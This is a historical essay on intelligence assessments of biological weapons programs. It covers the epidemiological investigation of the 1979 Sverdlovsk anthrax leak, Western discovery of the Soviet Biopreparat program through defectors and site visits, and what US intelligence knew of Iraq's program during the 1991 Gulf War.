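After removing three people whose tissue did not support the diagnosis and adding one unidentified man, the team counted 66 deaths. With 11 survivors, this made 77 patients.

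Most of the victims had lived or worked in the south of the city, but the few who had done neither helped date the exposure. Five men from other districts had attended classes for military reservists at Compound 32, an army base next to Compound 19. A diary left by one of them showed that the classes began on the morning of Monday, April 2, and relatives recalled that the men went home every evening. If the reservists caught anthrax at the base, they caught it during the day in the first week of April.

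The team then mapped where patients had probably been in the daytime that week. It placed most workers at their workplaces, reservists at the base, and pensioners, night workers and people on vacation at home. Both home and work addresses were known for 66 of the 77 patients. Of these, 57 were placed in a narrow strip that ran about four kilometers from Compound 19 south to the edge of the city. Three more lived in the strip. The other six included a truck driver, a pipe layer and a telephone worker, whose jobs could have taken them into it. The ceramics factory, where 18 of the patients had worked, was also in the strip.

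Livestock deaths extended the line into the countryside. According to veterinary reports and Soviet publications, animals died of anthrax in six villages in April 1979, all along the same axis. One was Kashino, which N.N. had named in *Possev*. The farthest, Abramovo, was 50 kilometers from Compound 19. Seven sheep and a cow belonging to different owners died or had to be slaughtered there between April 5 and April 10, but the villagers said that no person there had caught the disease.

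The last thing to check was the wind direction, which the city's airport had reported every three hours. A research center in Colorado held the data. Between the reservists' arrival and the first human illness, the wind blew along the line of cases only on April 2, when it came from the north-northwest from four in the morning until seven in the evening. During the rest of April, fewer than 2 percent of the reports showed wind from that direction. The first people and the first sheep with confirmed anthrax fell ill or died two to three days after April 2.

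A cloud of spores drifting from Compound 19 on April 2 explains all of this, while infected meat explains very little of it. Buyers would have taken the meat home, so the cases would have followed the markets and roads. Meat from one delivery might have infected the ceramics workers, and a contaminated meal at the base might have infected the reservists, but neither would have put the victims in a line with sheep 50 kilometers away. Einsel had been right that the victims' work mattered more than their households.

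A Russian official objected that a leak from Compound 19 should have caused most cases beside it, but many of the victims were farther south. Meselson and colleagues answered that a cloud widens as it travels. People farther away breathe in less, but the cloud reaches more of them, so the number of cases falls off much more slowly than the dose. The team also had no interviews from inside Compound 19, though the government's list included five of its residents. Some documents mention a sheep slaughtered on March 28 and another that died on April 3, which would support the Soviet claim that the animals fell ill first, but the team found no record of a diagnosis for either. Nobody has explained why no victim in the study was younger than 24.

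The dates also removed the objection Medvedev had raised in 1980. If everyone breathed in the spores on April 2, symptoms most often began nine to ten days later, and in some patients about six weeks later. Experiments on monkeys in the 1950s and 1960s had already shown that spores could lie in the lungs for weeks before causing disease. Medvedev, the CIA and the DIA had all assumed that inhaled anthrax causes illness within days. That assumption led the skeptics to reject a single airborne release and the American analysts to add an unnecessary second wave of deaths from contaminated meat.

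The Soviet and American accounts contained other errors. The Soviet physicians had wrongly denied that there were any cases of inhalational anthrax or any cases among military personnel. The CIA had believed that the army ran the medical response, and counted this as strong evidence of a weapons accident. The physicians were right that it had not, and Meselson and colleagues found that soldiers had taken little or no part in the response. Local fire brigades had washed the trees and the outsides of buildings, which may be how the story of spraying from aircraft began.

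The number of deaths is less certain than the route of infection. Meselson and colleagues thought the government's list included most or all of the dead. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (2026), a review of outbreaks that began with laboratory accidents, notes that witnesses put the toll at about 105, but treats the true figure as unknown because the KGB removed the records. Adding a few dozen missing victims would not change the map of cases much, unless they were all somewhere else.

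### Later studies of the outbreak

Researchers have since used the Sverdlovsk outbreak to study anthrax, and some of their results bear on the old dispute. In *Sverdlovsk Revisited* (2006), Dean Wilkening, a physicist at Stanford University, tested four mathematical models of inhaled anthrax against the Sverdlovsk cases and against experiments on monkeys. The monkeys had fallen ill within one to five days, while the median in Sverdlovsk was ten. Wilkening showed that the dose accounts for the difference. The monkeys had received very high doses and most of the people in Sverdlovsk very low ones, and a spore is likely to take longer to start growing at a low dose. CISAC, the Stanford center where he worked, reported that he could rule out two of the four models but had too little data to choose between the others.

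This helped explain the length of the outbreak, but it was not independent proof of the release, because Wilkening took the April 2 date from the earlier study. *Mechanistic within-host mathematical model of inhalational anthrax* (2025) also took the date from that study, and it used the dates when 30 of the victims fell ill because there is little other information on human cases.

The Russian defense ministry made a different argument, which genetic work addressed. In a 1998 interview that Wampler and Blanton quote, General Valentin Yevstigneyev said that foreign experts had found four strains of anthrax in the victims, and that a single military accident could not have released four. He had also run a computer analysis of the possible causes, in which sabotage meant to discredit the institute had scored highest. American researchers had reported that year that different victims carried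 different strains. But this finding did not support the meat account either, because the Soviet physicians had traced the outbreak to one lot of bone meal and said that all their samples contained the same strain.

The samples were hard to study because the preservative, formalin, breaks DNA into short pieces. *Single Nucleotide Polymorphism Typing of Bacillus anthracis from Sverdlovsk Tissue* (Okinaka, Henrie and colleagues, 2008) used a small set of genetic markers to place the bacteria from one patient in one of 12 known groups. *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens* (Sahl, Pearson and colleagues, 2016) recovered almost the whole genome from two victims' tissue, although only about 1 percent of the DNA sequenced came from the bacterium. It compared the genome with those of 193 other strains. The closest relatives were two strains used in Asian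 vaccines, and the rest of the group came mostly from animals that had died of anthrax in Eastern Europe.

Sahl and colleagues found no sign of genetic engineering and none of the mutations that make anthrax resistant to common antibiotics. They saw no mixture of strains in these two victims but could not exclude one in others. A natural strain fits a military source and a natural outbreak equally well, because the Soviet program had taken its own production strain from nature. The genome therefore identifies the kind of anthrax that killed these two people, but the evidence for how it reached them still comes from the tissue, the map of cases and the wind records.

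### What the outbreak left unknown

The investigation proved that anthrax spores had escaped into the air from a Soviet military site on April 2, 1979. Meselson and colleagues wrote that they still did not know what work had gone on there or what had caused the release. The DIA's theory of an explosion has not held up. According to later accounts from people connected with the weapons program, maintenance workers at a plant that produced spores failed to replace a filter in an exhaust vent. Russia has never published an investigation that would confirm this account. President Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party's chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979, publicly blamed the military in May 1992, but his generals continued to deny it.

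The BWC permits defensive research, so whether the release also proved a violation depended on the site's purpose. Officers from the facility told Russian reporters that they had been developing a better vaccine. According to a U.S. State Department cable (1988), the Soviet government had declared the site to the United Nations in October 1987 as part of a microbiology institute for biological defense, with branches in Kirov, Zagorsk and Aralsk. By the late 1980s, the U.S. and Soviet governments agreed that the military studied dangerous microbes in Sverdlovsk and disagreed only about why.

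Estimates of the amount released differ too widely to settle that question. A large release would suggest a weapons program, because a vaccine laboratory has no use for a large stock of dry spores. American government figures were thousands of times larger than those of Meselson and colleagues, who thought the quantity could have been small enough to come from defensive research. Wampler and Blanton report that William Patrick, a veteran of the old American weapons program, and other experts "hooted" when Meselson presented his estimate. Each calculation depends on how many spores it takes to infect a person, which nobody knows well. The testimony of people who had worked in the program has counted for more than the victims' bodies and the map, which could not settle the question.

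The outbreak did not show outsiders how large the program was. The March 1980 assessment referred to a program "at this Sverdlovsk facility", and the evidence could support no broader claim. Compound 19 belonged to the defense ministry, whose laboratories Western analysts had suspected for years. Biopreparat, which ran much of the newer and larger effort, had no part in the accident, so even a complete set of tissue samples and wind records from April 1979 would have given an investigator no reason to look for it.

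## Soviet defectors and the site visits they led to, 1989 to 1994

Western governments did not learn how large Biopreparat was until ten years after the Sverdlovsk accident, although the United States had spent much of that time publicly accusing the Soviet Union of violating the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). According to the State Department (2025), a January 1984 report to Congress was the first of its compliance reports to make this accusation. The Defense Intelligence Agency made similar charges in a 1986 pamphlet. Analysts based such claims on satellite images of military sites, intercepted communications, émigrés' reports and reviews of Soviet scientific papers.

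In the PBS Frontline interview *Dr. Christopher Davis*, the British specialist who wrote of "nuclear blindness" said that by the mid-to-late 1980s his staff firmly believed there was a large secret Soviet program. They knew "quite a lot of the bones" and a little of the detail, but almost none about weapons.

Many senior officials, including Doug MacEachin of the CIA, gave these warnings little credence. Davis recalled that academic scientists had cast doubt on the charges about Sverdlovsk and Southeast Asia, and that a government had to be very sure before making so serious an accusation. Frank Malinoski, then a clinical investigator at the US Army's infectious disease institute, partly blamed the intelligence agencies. In Frontline's *Frank Malinoski*, he says that they compartmentalized what they knew and "marketed" it badly to scientists and the public, while nuclear and chemical threats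 competed for the same attention. Better marketing might have led more people to listen to the analysts, but they would still have had little evidence of what went on inside the buildings.

During the same years, the United States took a harder line on a Soviet violation it could photograph. A large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, broke the treaty on missile defenses because of its location. According to New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance*, American officials told Moscow that no new agreement on strategic weapons was possible until it corrected this violation. They had no comparable evidence about biological weapons to support such a demand.

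### Vladimir Pasechnik

In 1975, at the age of 38, Pasechnik got the chance to lead his own institute in his native Leningrad. He needed five years to find staff, equipment and buildings for the Institute of Especially Pure Biopreparations, which began work in earnest in 1980. Its task was to study how to make disease agents more effective as weapons. In his first interview, published by the journalist Mark Urban in *The Cold War's Deadliest Secret* (1993), Pasechnik said he had defected out of "disgust" with the work and a wish to help stop it.

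Pasechnik defected during a business trip in late October 1989. Smithson notes that only a handful of the most trusted weapons scientists could go abroad, which helps explain why no senior insider had defected before. Urban wrote that the trip was to Britain, but later historians give a more detailed account, in which Pasechnik walked into the British embassy in Paris and asked for asylum, and British intelligence checked his identity and flew him to England within hours. The public did not learn his name until Urban's article appeared in January 1993.

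He knew his own institute well and a fair amount about Biopreparat's larger centers at Obolensk, south of Moscow, and Koltsovo, near Novosibirsk in Siberia. Because his laboratories were in the middle of a city, they used harmless vaccine strains, while Obolensk handled the dangerous bacteria. Nobody told him directly why the government had founded his institute, so he worked out its aims from top-secret documents he received as director. He said he learned only after defecting that the work violated an international treaty, the BWC. This claim may be self-serving, but Davis suspected that many of the Soviet staff he met in 1991 had never heard of the treaty either.

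Pasechnik knew less about the defense ministry's institutes, which had their own staff and budget, and about the decisions of the country's leaders. He believed that many high officials must have known Biopreparat's real purpose. This was a reasonable inference from how the Soviet system worked, but he had not seen anyone tell them.

British specialists questioned him for months and brought in colleagues from other fields. An early message about his account dismayed Davis because it indicated that much of the program was strategic, meaning that it could decide a whole war by striking the enemy's homeland. Until then, analysts had been debating whether any Soviet biological weapons were meant for battlefield or strategic use.

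The two governments first compared Pasechnik's account with what they already had on file. Malinoski says that it agreed with information American intelligence had gathered over time from several areas. This made Pasechnik credible, but it could not confirm what only he had reported, including his most alarming claims. Somebody would have to visit the places he had named to check those.

Pasechnik's account raised the Western estimate of the program's size tenfold, but nobody has established the exact figure since. Urban's article gives Biopreparat 25,000 employees and a yearly budget of 100 million rubles in the 1980s. Davis's *Nuclear Blindness* puts its staff at 50,000 or more, at 52 sites, and adds about 15,000 people in defense ministry facilities. The sum, about 65,000, matches Smithson's total, but she counts only some 30,000 of Biopreparat's people as part of the weapons program and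 places a further 10,000 or so under the agriculture ministry. Davis and Smithson therefore differ by about 20,000 people on Biopreparat itself. Much of the difference probably comes from whom they count, since Davis's 52 sites include workshops, garages and establishments that existed only as cover.

### Private protests and the Katayev papers

For more than six months, the British and American governments said nothing to Moscow about what they had heard. President George H. W. Bush met Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, at Malta on December 2 and 3, 1989, but did not raise the subject. Germany's future and Gorbachev's weakening position at home seemed more pressing.

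Soviet officials realized what Pasechnik could reveal and began to prepare for questions. Historians can follow some of their arguments because Vitaly Katayev, a staff member of the Communist Party's Central Committee, kept papers that are now at Stanford University. These papers are a rare exception to the secrecy around the program's records. The American journalist David Hoffman summarized eight of them in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010).

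The first is a draft memorandum of December 19, 1989, on the Sverdlovsk outbreak. It records a high-level decision to keep blaming natural causes, while hinting that the military compound might have been involved. On January 5, 1990, the foreign ministry circulated a draft to 15 people, suggesting a slightly more open line. It proposed telling the West that the accident was under investigation and exchanging some information with the Americans.

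Dmitri Yazov, the defense minister, objected five days later. He wrote that there had been no accident at the compound, and that an exchange would contradict all earlier Soviet statements that the country had never had biological weapons. The next day Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, withdrew the passage as "unfortunate ambiguous wording". Katayev and another party official complained that Karpov should never have circulated it. Yazov was right about the contradiction, because the government had denied everything for so long that even a small disclosure would have exposed its earlier denials.

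On May 14, 1990, the British and American ambassadors, Rodric Braithwaite and Jack Matlock, delivered a joint protest in Moscow. According to the notes of the Soviet official who received them, they said they had information about a large secret biological weapons program. The protest was private, and Davis later explained that London and Washington wanted to settle the matter without publicly condemning the Soviet government.

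Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for military industry, wrote to Gorbachev about the program the next day, at Gorbachev's request. Hoffman calls Zaikov's account very selective and concludes from it that Soviet officials lied to one another as well as to foreigners. How much Gorbachev already knew is disputed. Smithson writes that he approved a five-year plan for the program in 1987, but her main source is Ken Alibek, who later defected. Hoffman considers Gorbachev's role before the letter unclear. The letter is weak evidence that Gorbachev was ignorant of the program, since he had just received a foreign protest and might have wanted a version he could repeat.

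Two days after the letter, the American secretary of state, James Baker, raised the matter with his Soviet counterpart, Eduard Shevardnadze, in a limousine on the way to a monastery at Zagorsk. The town also had a military virology institute. Baker gave Shevardnadze a short paper on what the United States knew, and later recalled him saying that "he didn't think it could be so" but would check.

Bush spoke to Gorbachev about the program at Camp David on June 2, and Baker supplied a second paper in July. Officials then met twice in Zaikov's office to draft a reply. Shevardnadze's talking points on August 1 included the sentence "We have no biological weapons." In his memoirs he alluded to an unpleasant story that might have made Baker doubt his honesty, and added that lying was "always unproductive".

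These papers show that senior ministers knowingly took part in the concealment during glasnost, Gorbachev's policy of openness. Western governments could not have used the papers at the time. They had Pasechnik's account, which the Soviet foreign minister contradicted, so they asked to see the sites.

### The visit of January 1991

The British and American team of 12 included medical and weapons specialists, intelligence officers and diplomats. Its members gathered in London in mid-December 1990, expecting to leave for Moscow within days, but Soviet negotiators delayed the trip by about two weeks, until January. The team prepared with antibiotics, protective suits and every vaccine they could think of. Over two weeks they visited four sites that the Soviet government described as civilian: Pasechnik's former institute in Leningrad, an immunology institute and the Obolensk complex near Moscow,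 and Vector, the virus research center at Koltsovo.

The visitors had about two days at each site. Their hosts filled much of the time with long speeches, insisted on taking any photographs themselves and forbade video. The visitors met perhaps 10 to 30 people at sites with thousands of employees. Everyone knew the itinerary in advance, and Davis found the buildings "clean and sparkling".

The staff could remove equipment and coach witnesses, but they could not easily disguise the buildings. One building at Obolensk was eight stories high, with three floors devoted to plague. Malinoski saw rows of fermenters a story and a half tall. He also found large emptied rooms, including a cold room two stories high and about 40 feet square, and nobody would say what the rooms had been for. At the immunology institute, Davis noticed a guardroom with weapons on the wall.

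In a dark room with a heavy steel chamber, Davis's hosts told him the light did not work. When a colleague passed him a pocket flashlight, a Soviet escort seized his hand and held on for some minutes, apparently taking the flashlight for a secret sampling device. Once inside, Davis saw that the inner steel of the door was badly dented, as if someone had set off small explosions to test how microbes spread. The hosts said the door had fitted poorly and workmen had used a hammer on it.

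Malinoski and Davis give different accounts of what staff at Koltsovo said about smallpox. Under an arrangement with the World Health Organization, only two laboratories, in Atlanta and Moscow, were supposed to hold the virus. Malinoski says that staff at Koltsovo told the visitors they were working with it. Davis remembers someone mentioning work on the DNA of a smallpox strain, then a flat denial that the site had the virus and a wait of an hour or more while his hosts telephoned their superiors. Both accounts could be true if one scientist said too much and his managers tried to retract it. Research on pieces of smallpox DNA does not require live virus, but Davis also saw test chambers that he thought made sense only for weapons work, and he says that others later confirmed what he suspected.

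Soviet officials said that most of what the visitors saw was for defense. They said that the test chambers helped them develop detectors and that using large fermenters was their usual practice. This was awkward because Biopreparat was supposed to be a civilian enterprise making medicines, and its managers were now saying that it did military work. But the BWC allows defensive work, so they had not admitted to violating it.

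The visitors replied that the sites were too large for a defensive program. Malinoski said the American defensive program managed with two buildings at Fort Detrick in Maryland, whereas these four sites were only part of a much larger organization. The difference was a good reason for suspicion, though a government that feared an American attack might also have overbuilt its defenses. When asked what proved that the hosts were lying, Malinoski first named earlier intelligence and Pasechnik's testimony, and only then the scale of the buildings. The visitors had gone to check Pasechnik's account and used it to interpret what they saw, and without it they might have reported only a list of oddities.

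Still, the visit tested the defector's account. The team could have found ordinary drug factories if the account were false, but it found large, guarded complexes of the kind he had described. The visitors could not establish what had stood in the empty rooms, whether any of the sites had produced agents for weapons, or what the defense ministry did elsewhere. They left more suspicious, but their report arrived in Washington while the government was preoccupied with the Gulf War.

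Moscow then asked for access to American sites in return. In December 1991 a Soviet delegation toured the remains of the American program, including the former weapons plant at Pine Bluff, Arkansas, where much of the equipment was gone or rusting. Davis believed the tour persuaded some of the delegates that the program had ended. He thought others told the new Russian leadership that the United States could restart its program within months, and argued for keeping something in reserve.

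### Yeltsin's admission and the agreement of September 1992

President Yeltsin abandoned the denials almost as soon as the Soviet Union dissolved. In early 1992, he stopped in Britain on his way to the United States and, according to Davis, told British leaders he had discovered that the biological weapons program was still running. He felt that Gorbachev's government had deceived him, and he promised to dismiss the program's chiefs, try to close its facilities and move the scientists to useful work. On April 11, 1992, he publicly confirmed that the program had existed and ordered it to stop.

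In a declaration to the United Nations later that year, the Russian foreign ministry acknowledged offensive research in Leningrad, Obolensk, Koltsovo and elsewhere, and said that all offensive work had ended on the day of Yeltsin's decree. Urban and the British and American governments found that claim too neat to believe. On August 24, 1992, Douglas Hurd, the British foreign secretary, and Lawrence Eagleburger, the acting American secretary of state, wrote privately to their Russian counterpart. They said they were "very concerned" that parts of the program were continuing in secret and without Yeltsin's knowledge.

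The letter described plague research more advanced than anything Pasechnik had known about when he left in 1989, so it must have drawn on a more recent source. Urban suspected that Western intelligence had recruited people inside Biopreparat. Any such recruits have not been publicly named. Grigory Berdennikov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, admitted to Urban that his ministry did not really know what Biopreparat was doing. "When we speak to those people they say 'no'," he said. "So what can we do?"

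In September 1992, Russia, Britain and the United States issued a joint statement in Moscow, usually called the trilateral statement. It allowed visits to any nonmilitary biological site at any time, as long as commercial secrets were protected, and left a working group to settle the terms for military sites. British and American teams visited more nonmilitary sites in Russia in 1993 and 1994, and Russian teams made return visits. The three governments never agreed on how to open the military sites, and the visits stopped.

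The officials who ran the program had begun to back away from Yeltsin's admission even before those visits began. In December 1992 Urban went to Pasechnik's old institute and interviewed his successor, Yevgeny Sventitsky, who said the institute had "never had any direct contact with making biological weapons". Urban told him that officials in Moscow had already confirmed the institute's role, but the managers did not change their story. Another scientist whispered to Urban not to believe the director.

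The Russian government later took the same position as the managers. Zilinskas writes that after Vladimir Putin became president, senior officials again described the Soviet program as purely defensive and lawful. Few outside specialists doubt Yeltsin's admission, but the Russian state no longer stands by it. The admission confirmed the program but did not give outsiders access to its files or its military sites.

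### Ken Alibek and Sergei Popov

Kanatjan Alibekov, who later took the name Ken Alibek, moved to the United States in the fall of 1992. He was a military doctor who had run one of the largest Soviet production plants and then become a deputy director of Biopreparat, which gave him a much wider view of the program than Pasechnik had. Malinoski had already met him in January 1991, when Alibek accompanied the visitors to all four sites. Malinoski thought Alibek knew more than anyone else on the Soviet side. Alibek answered questions when he had a safe answer, and otherwise responded with rhetoric or silence.

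*Nuclear Blindness* reports that after debriefing the defector, the British and American governments were certain enough of a continuing offensive program to confront Moscow about it again as late as 1993. According to *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, the defections of 1989 and 1992 together revealed the program's full size.

Other evidence supports Alibek's main claims. Pasechnik, who defected three years before him, described the same organization, and Yeltsin's government acknowledged several of its main sites. Former colleagues later gave historians and journalists much of the remaining detail.

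The main dispute is about quantities. In his memoir, *Biohazard*, Alibek wrote that the Soviet Union had stockpiled "hundreds of tons of anthrax" and dozens of tons of plague and smallpox. Smithson reports that the CIA and the US Department of Defense thought he exaggerated how much the country could make, or did make, in a year. Americans later entered the plant at Stepnogorsk, in newly independent Kazakhstan, under a US program that paid for dismantling Soviet weapons facilities. Smithson writes that one building there could have produced 300 metric tons of anthrax in ten months.

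The debriefers had thus been too quick to doubt Alibek about production capacity, but the plant did not prove him right about stocks, because a plant can be capable of making weapons without having produced a stockpile. In Frontline's *Plague War*, Matthew Meselson says that the Soviets called these plants standby facilities, and points out that the BWC bans making and storing biological weapons but not building a plant that could make them. Davis, too, believed that by the late 1980s the program could put part of its production on standby, to restart when war threatened. Alibek's figures for stocks may be right, but nobody has published records or measurements that would confirm them.

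He was also more reliable about work he had managed than about events he had heard of from colleagues, such as the smallpox outbreak in Aralsk. His most disputed technical claim was that Soviet scientists had combined smallpox with other viruses. Davis thought this was probably at the limit of what the program was attempting. According to Smithson, the director of Vector admitted only that his staff had combined other viruses with vaccinia, the much milder virus used in smallpox vaccine. That admission makes the claim more plausible but does not prove it.

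Alibek had reasons to make the program sound large, since he had been one of its leaders and, in the United States, made his living from what he knew about it. But the debriefers were also biased. They judged his numbers against what they thought a Soviet plant could do, and earlier Western estimates of the program had been far too low.

Sergei Popov, who worked on genetic engineering at both Koltsovo and Obolensk before he left Russia in 1992, says that nobody debriefed him for eight years. If that is right, the American and British governments neglected a scientist who could have checked some of Alibek's most surprising statements. For example, they could have asked him much sooner about an animal experiment that, Smithson writes, Alibek remembered him presenting at a meeting in Obolensk in the fall of 1989. This is Popov's own account, and an intelligence service would be unlikely to confirm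 or deny it. Even so, it suggests that agencies did not look very hard for a third witness once they had two famous defectors.

### What is still closed

No foreign team has inspected the defense ministry's biological institutes, which did much of the testing and production. Davis wrote in 1999 that outsiders also did not know what had become of the plans for using the weapons, the thousands of staff, or the cultures from which the plants would have started production in wartime. According to the Bangor Daily News article *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), Leitenberg and Zilinskas believe the strains probably still exist in the freezers of Russian military laboratories.

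The US government goes further. In April 2025 the State Department assessed that Russia "maintains an offensive biological warfare program" and that it had absorbed the Soviet program instead of dismantling it. The department cited several facts:

- Russia has never mentioned its defense ministry sites in the annual declarations that BWC members exchange.
- It has made it a crime to disclose information about the Soviet program.
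- It spent millions of dollars renovating the military virology institute at Sergiyev Posad, the town that Baker knew as Zagorsk, and the work continued in 2024.

Arms Control Today (2005) reported nearly the same finding twenty years earlier, when the department objected to Russian secrecy and to the influence of officials from the Soviet program. Most of the public evidence shows that Russia is hiding its military laboratories and has kept them in use, but a state could do both for a secret defensive program. The department presumably has classified evidence for its stronger claim. Readers without access to that evidence cannot check the claim, much as readers in the 1980s could not check the American charges.

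The problem of access arose again in early October 2026, when an employee of a Russian plague research institute died in Siberia. Atlantic Council's *Five things to know about the death at Russia’s anti-plague laboratory* (2026) describes the official accounts as conflicting. Knox (2026) reported in *State Department requests additional information from Moscow on plague* that the United States had formally asked for more details. Washington also warned Moscow that withholding them ran counter to its international health obligations, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *U.S. Escalates Pressure On Russia Over Siberia Lab Death* (2026).

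These reports contain no evidence of weapons work. Russia's anti-plague institutes have a real public health role, because plague occurs naturally in parts of the former Soviet Union. But the Soviet health ministry also had such institutes look for microbes that might be useful as weapons, and in 2016 Zilinskas described the institutes as still closed to outsiders.

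## What intelligence knew about Iraq by the 1991 war

In 1990, while Britain and the United States were privately confronting Moscow about Biopreparat, their intelligence agencies were trying to find out what Iraq had. They correctly judged that Iraq had a biological weapons program and that its two main agents were anthrax and botulinum toxin, the poison that causes botulism. They were much worse at identifying where the work took place. By Iraq's later account, nearly all of both agents came from two plants that coalition aircraft never attacked.

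### The warnings of 1989 and 1990

In January 1989 an unnamed Israeli official said that Iraq had developed "a military biological capacity" and had finished the research phase. According to Smithson's *Germ Gambits*, the press named the agents as anthrax, cholera and typhoid. The official was close on timing, as Iraq later declared that Al Hakam, a new plant in the desert south of Baghdad, had started making botulinum toxin that month. But botulinum toxin was not among the three agents named, and American intelligence did not identify Al Hakam until after the war.

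In 1989, Israeli and American agencies identified Salman Pak, a guarded complex on a bend of the Tigris southeast of Baghdad, as a biological research site. UNMOVIC's *Compendium*, a history by the UN commission that succeeded UNSCOM, traces biological work there to the 1970s, when a secret institute had a center on the same peninsula. Iraq dissolved the institute in January 1979 and imprisoned some of its staff for exaggerating their results. It built new laboratories nearby in the early 1980s. Iraqi officials said these were for testing food and water, but UNMOVIC thought some of the facilities did not fit that purpose. The weapons scientists moved in during 1987.

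In April 1990, Iraq's president, Saddam Hussein, told a visiting delegation led by Senator Robert Dole that Iraq had chemical weapons but denied that it had biological ones. After Iraq invaded Kuwait that August, American agencies produced several new estimates. CIA analysts thought that Iraq had made about 1,000 liters of biological agents. Iraq later declared that Al Hakam alone had made more than thirteen times that amount of botulinum toxin by the end of August.

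Analysts had these figures but knew of very few sites. The Department of Defense's *Iraqi BW Capabilities* (1996), an assessment written after July 1990 and later declassified, lists Salman Pak as the only confirmed site. It also lists three suspected sites: a laboratory inside a military complex at Taji, and a vaccine plant and an infant formula plant at Abu Ghraib, west of Baghdad. The analysts had heard of the vaccine plant but did not know exactly where it was.

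The agencies had no known informant comparable to Pasechnik. In mid-1989 a source reported that Iraq was testing biological agents on army deserters in the southern marshes. The CIA's *Intelligence Related to Possible Sources of Biological Agent Exposure* (2000), a review of the evidence for veterans of the war, says the source was reliable but passing on hearsay. Analysts sought other evidence about the place, found none and gave the story little weight.

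### The claim that Iraq had filled weapons

The CIA's boldest statement was that Iraq had loaded anthrax and botulinum toxin into bombs and artillery rockets and deployed them in "militarily significant" numbers. Smithson dates the statement to just before the war, but according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, the CIA finished the study containing it in March 1991, after the fighting had ended. Although the study describes the situation on January 15, the day before the bombing began, its later completion makes it weak evidence of what analysts were telling commanders at the time.

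Before the war, American agencies believed that Iraq had probably put both agents into weapons, but had little evidence for this. In September 1990 the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) reported no evidence of a biological warhead for Iraq's Scud missiles. The CIA later acknowledged that during the conflict it had no reliable intelligence that Iraq had filled or deployed biological weapons.

The belief nevertheless turned out to be largely correct. Iraq later declared that it had filled 157 bombs and 25 missile warheads in December 1990. The DIA may have been right about the missiles in September, because the warheads were not yet filled. The March study was right about bombs and apparently wrong about artillery rockets, which Iraq tested but did not declare filling. According to the Department of Defense's *Biological Warfare Investigation* (2001), the agencies also knew little about aflatoxin,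 a poison made by mold that Iraq had put into some of the weapons.

Experts who saw the prewar intelligence told Smithson that it was "based more on probabilities than evidence", very limited on specific sites, and even "a fantasy in some way". Robert Gallucci, who became UNSCOM's deputy chief, called the biological estimate "mostly deductive". The deduction was sensible, because Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran and its own Kurdish citizens, feared Israel's weapons and had capable microbiologists. Such reasoning can show that a government probably wants biological weapons, but not which buildings it uses to make them.

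Intelligence about Iraq's biological weapons was enough to justify protecting soldiers. A military medical board recommended vaccination against anthrax and botulism on August 30, 1990, but there was not enough vaccine for everyone. Robert Kadlec, a doctor who later inspected Iraqi sites for UNSCOM, saw the shortage as a sign that the United States had lacked a solid assessment before the war.

### The bombing as a test

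General Charles Horner, who ran the air campaign, recalled intelligence warnings that bombing Iraq's biological weapons stores could spread anthrax and toxin on the wind (Los Angeles Times, *General Reveals Gulf War Air Strategy*, 1991). The coalition bombed them anyway, and its target list is a good record of where the intelligence agencies thought the program was.

The list began with Salman Pak, Taji and the two Abu Ghraib plants, and a site at Latifiyah was added in February 1991. The Department of Defense's *Iraq's Chemical and Biological Warfare Capability* (1996), a paper dated March 15, 1991, reported that bombs had destroyed 11 of the 13 suspect buildings at these five sites and badly damaged the other two. It estimated that Iraq would need at least five to eight years to restore its biological program to prewar levels, though it could build a minimal capability much sooner. But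 Al Hakam, which was not on the list, was still standing and, by Iraq's account, held several thousand liters of leftover agent.

Iraq eventually declared nine places where it had made biological agents. The coalition had bombed five of them, including Al Muthanna, the main chemical weapons plant. According to UNSCOM, the bombs had not damaged the production areas at any of the five. Iraq said it had made no agents in those areas for at least six months before the attacks.

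The table compares the American view with later findings by UN inspectors and Iraq's declarations, as Smithson, the CIA and UNMOVIC report them.

| Site | American view during the war | Later findings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salman Pak | Confirmed site; bombed | Research center from 1987, with some production until mid-1990 | Right |
| Al Taji | Suspected production site; bombed | Made a little toxin in 1988, before its equipment went to Al Hakam | Right, but out of date |
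| Al Hakam | Not identified; not bombed | Main production plant from 1989 | Missed |
| Al Daura | Known as a civilian vaccine plant; not bombed | Made toxin in late 1990 | Missed |
| Al Muthanna | Known chemical weapons plant; bombed | Also did biological research and filled the biological weapons | Biological role missed |
| Hiding places for filled weapons | Unknown; not bombed | Three burial sites and an abandoned railway tunnel | Missed |
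| Al Kindi (Abu Ghraib) | Suspected production site; bombed | Veterinary vaccine plant whose equipment went to Al Hakam | Mostly wrong |
| Al Latifiyah | Suspected production site; bombed | No known production | Wrong |
| Abu Ghraib infant formula plant | Suspected production site; bombed | No agents confirmed; links to the program unexplained | Wrong on present evidence |

UNSCOM could not verify Iraq's figures for how much it made at each site, and the CIA thought the true amounts could have been several times higher. This uncertainty does not affect the main result, because UNSCOM established Al Hakam's role and destroyed the plant in 1996.

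Analysts were right to suspect the equipment at Al Kindi, a production line that Iraq moved to Al Hakam before the bombing. The CIA also concluded that Al Kindi might have made small amounts of one agent. Smithson nonetheless counts the site as an error, and it is not among the six sites that have their own chapters in UNMOVIC's history.

During the war, pilots attacked purpose-built bunkers, but Iraq had hidden its filled weapons in pits and a tunnel to protect them from the bombing. In June 1991, the CIA received reliable intelligence on five of the hiding places. Iraq declared three of the same places four years later.

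### Fences, guards and air filters

Photographs could not show what a laboratory was growing, so analysts looked for outward signs of secret and dangerous work. Smithson lists fences, guard towers, air defenses and large air-handling systems. Analysts saw triple fencing around the laboratory at Salman Pak, and separate fencing, many vents and a probable waste incinerator at Taji. The DIA compared a building at one bombed site to the fire station at Salman Pak.

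Heavy security was a poor guide to biological weapons sites because Iraq guarded many places for other reasons. Al Muthanna had three perimeter fences, gun towers and air defenses, according to the Middle East Policy Council. These would have suited a chemical weapons plant just as well, so they did not show that biologists also worked there. Al Daura made vaccine against foot-and-mouth disease and lacked heavy security. Iraq converted it to toxin production only in autumn 1990, and exterior photographs would have shown little change.

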